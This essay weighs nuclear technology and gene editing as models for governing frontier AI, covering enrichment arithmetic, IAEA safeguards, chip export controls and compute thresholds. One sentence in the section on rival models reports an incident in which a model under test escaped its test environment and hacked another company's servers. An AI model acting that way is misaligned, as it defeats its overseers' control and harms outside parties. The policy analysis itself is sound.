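# Nuclear Weapons, Nuclear Energy and Gene Editing as Models for Governing AI

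## Three dual-use technologies and how one becomes a model for another

Nuclear technology, gene editing and artificial intelligence (AI) are dual-use technologies, meaning that each can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Promoting the beneficial uses can therefore spread the harmful ones. Governments have overseen nuclear technology for about eighty years and genetic engineering for about fifty. Since 2023, politicians, scientists and AI companies have looked to both for measures that might be applied to AI, such as inspections, treaties and pauses. Judging those proposals requires some knowledge of the science behind each technology and a clear idea of when one case is evidence about another.

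The wider sense of "dual use" fits all three technologies, but some writers use the term more narrowly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear + Nonproliferation* reserves it for technology with both civilian and military applications. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) marks genetic engineering as not dual-use, though he notes that he is describing policy in the 1970s.

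### Fission in reactors and bombs

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. A reactor releases the energy slowly, to make electricity, and a bomb releases it "all at once", according to *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium, is called fissile material.

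Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 5% for an ordinary power reactor and ideally to about 93% for a bomb. The usual machine is a gas centrifuge, which spins a uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, and the gas near the axis, very slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next centrifuge in a long chain. The same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material. NTI's *Uranium Enrichment* makes clear that only legal prohibitions stop a country that can make reactor fuel from making bomb material.

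The arithmetic is worse than the percentages suggest. Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, starts from the amount of uranium that has to go in for each kilogram that comes out:

F/P = (x_p − x_t) / (x_f − x_t)

Here F is the feed, P the product, and the three x's are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a kilogram of reactor fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of feed, and a kilogram of bomb material (93% uranium-235) takes 232. Physicists measure the work of sorting in separative work units. The kilogram of reactor fuel takes 7.29 units and the kilogram of bomb material takes 202. But a country that starts with reactor fuel needs only 58 more units to make the kilogram of bomb material, because it did 71% of the work when it made the fuel.

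Natural uranium contains seven atoms of uranium-235 for every 993 of uranium-238. At 5% enrichment, there are only 133 atoms of uranium-238 for the same seven. Leaving losses aside, the plant has removed most of the unwanted atoms before the uranium is close to weapons grade. By Holdren's figures, the roughly 2,900 modern centrifuges that fuel one large reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 15 simple bombs a year, or about 30 of a more efficient design.

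Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which stays in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Obtaining enough fissile material is the hardest technical step towards a bomb, so specialists regard enrichment and reprocessing as the industry's two sensitive steps. A country can run reactors without owning either kind of plant, because it can buy its fuel abroad, usually for less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018).

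That gives nuclear policy a boundary to enforce, although a less clear one than people sometimes claim. Reprocessing has both civilian and military uses, although Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that it has no peaceful purpose. France and Japan, among others, reprocess used fuel to recover material for their reactors, and India used a civilian reactor programme as cover for a reprocessing plant that served its weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

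Two institutions are meant to keep peaceful nuclear technology from being used for weapons, and both recur throughout the debate about AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and inspections that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most states renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Those states must also accept IAEA safeguards.

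### Editing genes

CRISPR-Cas9, which scientists had turned into a gene-editing tool by 2013, cuts DNA at a place the user chooses. The user designs a short piece of RNA that matches the target DNA and guides an enzyme, Cas9, to it. The enzyme cuts both strands of the double helix, and the cell then repairs the break, often with small errors that can disable the gene. If the user also supplies a DNA template, the cell may instead copy the new sequence in. The enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and only some cells take the edit.

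Which cells are edited matters more for policy than how the tool works. Somatic editing changes body cells in a patient, such as the blood-forming cells of someone with sickle-cell disease, and any mistake affects only that patient. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos. It becomes heritable editing when someone intends a pregnancy, because the child would carry the change in nearly every cell and could pass it on. A laboratory can do either somatic or germline editing with much the same equipment. Moving from the treatments that regulators approve to the pregnancies that many countries forbid requires no facility comparable to an enrichment plant. Vermeer lists genetic engineering among the technologies without high barriers to entry.

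### Making and copying an AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers build them from compute (the computing power of specialised chips), data and skilled labour. They first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other material. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples in batches. After each batch, an algorithm uses the model's errors to adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts. Developers measure the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In post-training, they refine the model with human feedback and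 with problems whose answers a computer can check.

The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which may be an underestimate. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor who learns what worked can avoid much of this spending. Spending has also kept rising. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

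Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, who said he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file". Some developers publish their weights, and after that nobody can recall them.

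Distillation is a still cheaper route and needs no copy of the weights. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs a teacher, but it can spread frontier capabilities even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret.

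Producing a second kilogram of bomb-grade uranium takes another 202 units of separative work, whereas making a second copy of an AI model takes only a file transfer. Running the copy still requires chips, so some physical limits remain.

### When one case is evidence about another

An argument from analogy starts from a known precedent, the source case, and carries a conclusion over to a new one, the target case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, the basic form has three lines:

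1. The source and the target are alike in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

The conclusion of an argument from analogy never follows with certainty, and it is hard to judge how much support the analogy gives. Counting similarities does not settle the question. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "is the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody concludes from this similarity that congruent lines do too.

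Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter standard in 1966. In the source case, the shared features should be causally connected to the feature being carried over, and the target should not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. This standard rules out some good arguments, including one of Benjamin Franklin's. In 1749 he listed twelve traits that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory and inferred, without knowing the cause, that metal points would attract lightning too. But Franklin could test his inference, and he proposed doing so: "Let the experiment be made." Governments cannot test a global treaty by experiment before adopting it, so for policy it seems about right to require, as Hesse does, that the shared features be the ones that made the source case work.

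The test applies to objections as well as proposals. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things resemble each other. The comparison between chips and uranium therefore depends on whether chips stand to AI models roughly as enriched uranium stands to bombs, not on whether a chip resembles a lump of uranium. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences, but most of the twenty are irrelevant to any given proposal. For example, AI's decentralised development greatly affects whether anyone could inspect it, while the fact that it "can resemble human intelligence" has little bearing on this.

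Now take a short example: inspectors check nuclear material, so inspectors should check AI. Someone who says this usually has in mind that both are dangerous and dual-use. Those two features cannot carry the conclusion. Germs are dangerous and dual-use as well, yet the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection agency. Something else made nuclear inspection possible, and the argument depends on premises that the speaker has left out:

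1. Nuclear inspection works well enough to be worth copying. The record is decent but not spotless. Dozens of states could build nuclear weapons and only ten have done so, by Vermeer's count, though inspectors can hardly take all the credit. The six countries caught breaking the NPT through illicit nuclear work all did it at hidden sites.
2. It works because every route to a bomb runs through a scarce material that inspectors can find and measure.
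3. AI has a counterpart to that material. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since few companies and countries have them in quantity.
4. Inspectors could tell permitted activity from forbidden activity. For uranium the degree of enrichment gives them a number to check. An AI model has no such number, and one that helps chemists design a drug may also help someone design a nerve agent.
5. The dangerous thing stays where inspectors can reach it. Uranium stays in its container, and weights can leave over a network.
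6. States would let the inspectors in, and the safety gained would be worth the intrusion. Without this, the step from "inspectors do" to "inspectors should" has nothing under it.

The third premise is the strongest of those about AI, and the fourth looks like the weakest. Vermeer reaches a similar view from the other direction, arguing that the nuclear model loses much of its relevance if AI turns out to have no physical asset that authorities can monitor and control. Inspecting AI could still be a good idea in that case, but its supporters would have to argue for it without relying on the nuclear comparison.

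### Three uses of a precedent

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons make different kinds of arguments. Some want to show how grave the danger is. Their argument requires the scale and likelihood of harm to be comparable, but the technologies don't have to work in similar ways. In 2024, Vermeer thought this comparison was weak because planners could describe a nuclear war in concrete detail, down to the number of warheads, while accounts of an AI catastrophe were much vaguer.

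Others use the analogy to design an institution, such as an IAEA for AI. This is the most demanding use because an agency's powers have to suit what it controls. The design therefore depends on all six premises above and can fail if even one of them doesn't hold.

We can also learn from a precedent how rivals came to agree. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to lock in an American lead. The two superpowers agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) two decades later, when both were vulnerable and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If shared fear led these rivals to agree, the lesson could apply to AI even if chips and uranium had nothing in common.

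In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the comparison on similar grounds. She argues that much of its value does not depend on close similarity, because it supplies a vocabulary for talking about rivalry, makes it possible to discuss bold proposals, and provides warnings about what will not work. She is right about the vocabulary and the proposals, but the warnings depend on similarity more than she suggests. For example, "The 1946 plan failed because it favoured the leader, so a plan that favours today's leader in AI will fail" is an argument from analogy that holds only if the same cause is at work in both cases. Nor can anyone check whether a fairer plan would have succeeded in 1946.

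An analogy can therefore fail in one use and hold in another. The IAEA might be a poor blueprint for an AI agency because model weights are so easy to copy, while the diplomacy behind the NPT remains instructive. Human gene editing offers little insight into catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war and has no international inspectorate to imitate, but it may help explain how researchers agree to hold back. The choice of analogy also depends on the kind of AI. Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style governance could suit systems that pose grave risks, take great resources to build and depend on equipment that authorities can track. He thinks genetic engineering may be the better guide for systems that are just as risky but easily accessible.

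## Who has made the comparisons and what they asked for

Calls for global oversight of AI multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and many of the people who made them cited the IAEA. Their requests differed and have changed considerably since.

### The appeals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. On 22 May he and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that they expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. The three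 thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries would follow.

The proposal goes further than the name "an IAEA for AI" suggests. The IAEA does not decide how many reactors a state may run, but an agency that restricted AI deployment would be doing something close to that. Altman and his colleagues also suggested two ideas not modelled on the IAEA: governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or everyone could agree to cap how fast frontier capability grows each year. They wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, which in their view included the systems of the day.

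Later that month, hundreds of AI experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, signed it and quotes its main clause in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories asked for no agency, treaty or pause. They compared how bad the outcome could be, which may be why so many people with different politics could sign.

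On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, told reporters that the developers' warning of a threat on a par with nuclear war had to be taken seriously. The same day he said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Fortune (2023) described the IAEA in this context as a knowledge-based body with some regulatory powers, which is milder than the inspectorate OpenAI had in mind. SBS reported Guterres's caveat that only member states could create such an agency. He could appoint an advisory body himself, and he promised to do so.

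Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, compared the moment to "the advent of the nuclear age in 1945" in a statement from The Elders, a group of retired statesmen and stateswomen that she chaired at the time. The group called for an international AI safety body.

### Looser in 2024, more urgent in 2026

No such body appeared. After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Robinson complained that the commitments were still voluntary, and The Elders renewed their call. But the report from Guterres's advisory body recommended that the UN play a "connecting role" among the institutions already working on AI. The Elders welcomed this, though it was less than they had asked for. In a little over a year, the leading proposal at the UN had changed from an agency with some regulatory powers to a coordinator.

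By September 2026 the requests had become stricter again. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for internationally agreed "red lines", things that no one may do with AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The natural precedent for such prohibitions is a treaty that bans something. A candidate to succeed Guterres wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, 2026, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*). World leaders at the UN that month spoke of pacing, coordination and capacity-building. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed these calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

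Robinson returned to the subject in Time magazine on 17 September, with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases", and must now do the same for AI. Nuclear safeguards depend on inspectors who measure material, while epidemic control depends largely on countries reporting their own outbreaks. Citing both is a good way to show that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, but it helps much less in deciding what an institution for AI should look like.

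Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and now chairs it, called in July for a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. His model was FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help test models in areas that bear on national security, and models that met the standard would earn a "frontier" label. In August the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people who said that Hassabis had likened the planned body to the IAEA in talks with his peers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the report in *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), adding that he had discussed his plans with the US treasury secretary, Scott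 Bessent. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) called the proposed body a "global watchdog".

The IAEA's members are states, so China would have a seat in an AI agency built that way, but not in an American body funded by American companies. Hassabis's plan, as published in July, was much closer to FINRA, and the IAEA comparison makes it sound more international than it was. In October, in The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), he stressed that governments had to balance regulation against opportunity.

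Some of OpenAI's 2023 ideas have been revived without the international agency it proposed. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI improves itself, a request that resembles OpenAI's proposed cap on the growth of AI capabilities. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and according to Tang, Altman quickly did the same. OpenAI had suggested that companies act voluntarily first, but Tang doubts that voluntary pledges can hold without international cooperation.

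Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from them. He wanted international oversight so that humanity would stay in control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

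Participants at the summit also asked for wider access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that AI runs on, and the summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. The IAEA's history also pairs restraint with access, but nobody at the summit had made one a condition of the other.

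A day later Guterres told the UN Security Council that the technologies people trust most, including "aviation, medicine, nuclear energy", had earned that trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He used the word "binding" only for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which he urged states to start negotiating.

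In 2023 Guterres cited the IAEA, whose inspectors check on states. The three industries he named in 2026 are instead examples of making companies accountable, and national regulators do most of that work for medicines and reactors. So he was asking for an international framework while citing largely national successes. Nuclear energy is also an odd choice for a list of trusted technologies, because accidents such as Chernobyl, according to Vermeer, helped fix a fear of nuclear technology in the public mind. Guterres has become stricter about the deadline and vaguer about the form. A "framework" could be a treaty, an agency or a set of shared guidelines, which probably makes it easier for governments to agree.

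### What scholars have done with the nuclear comparison

Academics have discussed the comparison at greater length. Hatz reviewed 43 works. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that paired terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" and "nonproliferation" with artificial intelligence, then checked the reference lists of those she selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

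Hatz sorts the comparisons into four problem areas, starting with the early development of transformative technologies. Works in this area draw mostly warnings from the 1930s and 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He concludes that no AI laboratory should put off safety work until the last moment in the belief that it can keep its ideas secret and so keep its lead.

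Works on international security and strategy use the theory of arms races and deterrence, and look for inputs to AI that governments could control. Those on institutions and agreements often discuss the IAEA, usually with reservations. They cite the agency's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies, and the lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima. The remaining works, on domestic safety regulation, study how national regulators oversee reactors and aircraft, who pays after an accident, and how operators report near misses. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. That fits the pattern in the public appeals, since a national regulator can copy another country's regulator without waiting for Russia or China to agree.

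Hatz judges the comparison favourably as a whole but does not grade the individual inferences. She repeats the authors' own cautions that nobody can rerun history with one thing changed, that the atomic bomb is a single case, and that the historical record has its own biases. Her selection rules are another reason for care. She included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear domain and turned them into recommendations. Someone who considered the comparison and briefly dismissed it as useless would have had little chance of inclusion, so it is not very surprising that the included authors found uses for it.

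### Choosing the precedent, choosing the conclusion

A more basic objection is that people first decide what they want and then pick the precedent that supports it. Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering shows how easily this could happen. For example, a government might have to decide whether a company may publish the weights of its most capable model.

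The comparison with nuclear technology suggests that a government should not allow an AI model to be released openly. In 1946 the United States put all fissionable material, and the related technical information, under a government commission. The comparison with the internet supports open release, because the internet's designers shared their work openly and settled standards among themselves. The signatories of a 2023 statement published by Mozilla asked for the same openness in AI. Encryption suggests that a ban would fail, because the US government tried to restrict the spread of open-source cryptography and could not, and free-speech law made its legal authority to do so doubtful. Genetic engineering suggests waiting, since biologists in the 1970s held off on certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. The four comparisons lead to different answers, and none of them gives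 the government any information about the model itself.

Vermeer recommends first settling what kind of AI is at issue, and only then looking for the precedent with the same profile. If AI turned out to pose minimal risks, for instance, he would follow the example of the internet and leave most governance to private standards bodies. In every other case, he thinks the example of encryption should make policymakers wary of any measure that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

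This method is an improvement, but it does not settle the disagreement. People who favour the nuclear precedent already believe that the risks are catastrophic and that AI can be controlled through chips, while people who favour the internet precedent tend to deny at least one of these claims. The method makes them argue about AI, where evidence can accumulate, instead of about history. Vermeer also says that he chose his four technologies chiefly because influential people were already proposing them as models, so his selection came from the same debate that the method is supposed to make more rigorous.

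LawAI's *AI is Like…*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a pollutant, a judge and the new electricity. Nuclear weapons appear under the heading of critical strategic assets. Maas argues that proposing an AI body like the IAEA, the World Trade Organization or the European physics laboratory CERN implicitly compares AI to that body's subject matter. The comparison then affects whether policymakers think AI needs global governance and whether they think it feasible. He finds that analogies have the same effect in the courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the software a collage tool that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Others have compared it to an art inspector who only takes measurements, a comparison under which copyright law might not apply or training might count as fair use.

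Maas cites a 2011 experiment on how metaphors affect policy preferences, in which researchers described crime to some people as a beast and to others as a virus. Those who read about a beast leaned more towards tougher policing, and those who read about a virus gave more weight to remedies like those used in public health, but a majority of both groups still preferred tougher policing. If policymakers respond at all like those readers, a metaphor can change the outcome of a close decision, but not of every decision.

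In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, published by a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, Röhrlich argues that both sides of the AI debate oversimplify nuclear history. She is a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna. She disputes the claim, made by critics of the comparison, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. She replies that most proliferation crises were arguments over where that line ran. States drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. She also thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. It took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority, and several of the people involved thought they could not prevent the spread.

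Röhrlich's account of why President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 also bears on the appeals of 2023. Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and keep the bomb from spreading, but by her account he was also claiming leadership, drawing attention away from the military atom, and making nuclear development legitimate despite its risks. OpenAI's post is open to a similar reading. In it, OpenAI asked for an inspectorate and, a few paragraphs later, explained why it would be risky and difficult to stop anyone from building superintelligence. An agency that certified the leading companies as safe would also be approving their continued work. This doesn't make OpenAI's request insincere, or Eisenhower's, but it is a reason to ask who gains from a precedent as well as whether it fits.

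### Rival models, and mixing them

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, two specialists in international security, rejected the nuclear model within weeks of the first appeals. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), they pointed out that plutonium and enriched uranium leave traces that inspectors can measure, while AI is essentially software. They also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, a claim that has held up less well. Tang describes an incident in 2026 in which a model under test at OpenAI broke out of its test environment and hacked into another AI company's servers. This was far from a catastrophe, but the concern is less hypothetical than it was in 2023.

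Afina and Lewis suggested the US drug regulator and the UN's climate panel and telecommunications agency as models instead of the IAEA. They also thought the control of human gene editing was worth studying. Several works in Hatz's review suggest CERN and civil aviation as models. The OPCW, Üzümcü's former organisation, is another candidate because its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as government sites.

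| Existing body | What it does | What a counterpart for AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Pools its members' money for physics research | Run a shared laboratory for AI research |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published climate science for governments | Give all governments the same evidence on AI |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards that national authorities apply, and audits those authorities | Set safety standards for AI and check that national regulators enforce them |
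| OPCW | Verifies the ban on chemical weapons | Verify a ban on specified uses or capabilities |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Decides which drugs may go on sale in the United States | Let products out in stages, after audits and risk assessments |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Sets technical standards and regularly revises the rules on radio | Keep AI standards up to date as the technology changes |

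These bodies do such different jobs that nobody needs to choose only one. According to Hatz, most writers who have compared them think it a mistake to copy any single institution, and several would combine functions from a number of them. This is the best reply to the charge that the precedent decides the conclusion. Asking for "an IAEA" means accepting the whole agency, including its assumptions about uranium, whereas someone who asks how governments have got trustworthy evidence, set standards or checked compliance can look at several cases for each job and drop the ones that don't fit.

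The UN has already begun to work this way. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives every country the same evidence, much as the IPCC does for climate, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country take part in the discussion. In November 2026, Guterres asked mostly for the parts that are still missing: common baselines, verification methods, incident reports, and independent oversight.

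Borrowing only part of an institution has its own risk, because that part may have depended on something that wasn't borrowed. ICAO, for example, cannot punish a country that ignores its standards, but other countries can turn away that country's aircraft, which is a serious problem for its airlines. An AI model needs no landing rights because people abroad can use it over a network, so an ICAO for AI would need some other penalty. In "Chips for Peace", a plan included in Hatz's review, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes that participating states jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, especially advanced chips, to any state that stays out.

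## Controlling fissile material and controlling AI chips

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need something to count. Nuclear inspectors count fissile material, and many proposals would have AI inspectors count advanced chips. Both are scarce manufactured goods that few plants can make. But the amount of fissile material in a bomb hardly changes over decades, while the number of chips needed for a given AI model keeps falling.

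### A bomb's worth of material

Knowledge of how to design a simple bomb spreads, but fissile material is much harder to get because it has to come from an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which few countries have. The material is radioactive, which helps instruments find and measure it. Good engineering can reduce the amount a bomb needs, but physics limits the reduction. By Holdren's figures, an efficient design still needs about half as much uranium as a simple one.

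The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 27 kilograms of uranium at 93% enrichment. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 1.5 tonnes of uranium at the 5% enrichment used in reactor fuel. These figures allow for processing losses, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

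The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, if it had everything else ready. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take seven to ten days. Pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore have to check stored plutonium far more often than stored reactor fuel.

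The exact figures depend on more than physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states already underfund it, so its choice of 8 kilograms is partly a matter of budgets. Still, the IAEA's values for uranium date from 1980, and the two figures for plutonium differ only by a factor of two.

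### The suppliers' club

Controlling the material also means controlling the equipment that makes it. In 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting to agree on stricter export rules. They extended an existing list of sensitive exports to cover enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is not based on a treaty, now has 48 participating governments. They follow one set of guidelines for nuclear exports and another for related goods.

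The Nuclear Suppliers Group's main condition is that a buyer without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, not only on what it is buying. Members have mostly kept to this, although NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* records that Russia sold fuel to India, citing safety. A common rule also protects careful exporters from losing sales to careless ones.

Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. The countries that make AI chips have had no experience comparable to the nuclear explosion that prompted nuclear exporters to act, and their controls so far owe more to rivalry with China than to a shared fear of AI.

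### Who makes the chips

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates the production of the most advanced chips. TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, considers this supply easier to control than the nuclear one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in the production of AI chips have between one and three. The chip companies are all in the United States or in places friendly to it: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

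Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a counterpart to the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states whose AI industry met international safety standards. They would start by giving every such chip an identity number and recording each sale in a registry, which would need reports from as few as six companies. Supplier audits would come next, possibly followed by chips that can confirm their own location. He cites an estimate that these chips are fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so nobody would have to track laptops or phones.

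Suppliers can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium because the factories that make them are difficult to build, and they can withhold AI chips for the same reason. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects this comparison. It argues that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places, whereas anyone can eventually learn to make chips, so AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that suppliers can reliably keep from those who want it. This misdescribes the nuclear case, because plutonium and enriched uranium are also manufactured, and full safeguards begin only after uranium has been mined and purified.

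The critics have a stronger case about how long this will last. They expect Chinese companies to copy the technology eventually, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Belfield thought in 2024 that smuggling was fairly minor and that a fully Chinese supply chain was years or decades away. Either way, export controls create a delay whose length depends on progress in Chinese factories, which suppliers can slow but not stop.

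A chip may also be more like a centrifuge than like enriched uranium. Enriched uranium becomes part of the bomb, whereas a chip can be reused to train other models, and the finished models can be moved elsewhere. Belfield himself compares AI training to enrichment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls the export of equipment, is therefore a better precedent for chip policy than the significant quantity. A chip registry shows who could train a powerful model, but not which models already exist.

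### A threshold that drifts

Lawmakers have nevertheless tried to create an equivalent of the significant quantity for AI by counting the computation used to train a model. By 2024, according to Belfield, 10^26 FLOP had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, a draft Chinese law and an American executive order that has since been withdrawn all used compute this way. Developers who train a model above a threshold may have to notify the government, test the model for dangerous abilities or report how they protect its weights.

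Compute is only a proxy for danger. Belfield argues for counting it because it can be estimated in advance, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it, when it may be too late to prevent a theft. Counting compute also doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want governments to be able to halt large training runs altogether, argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests can miss a danger no one has thought to test for.

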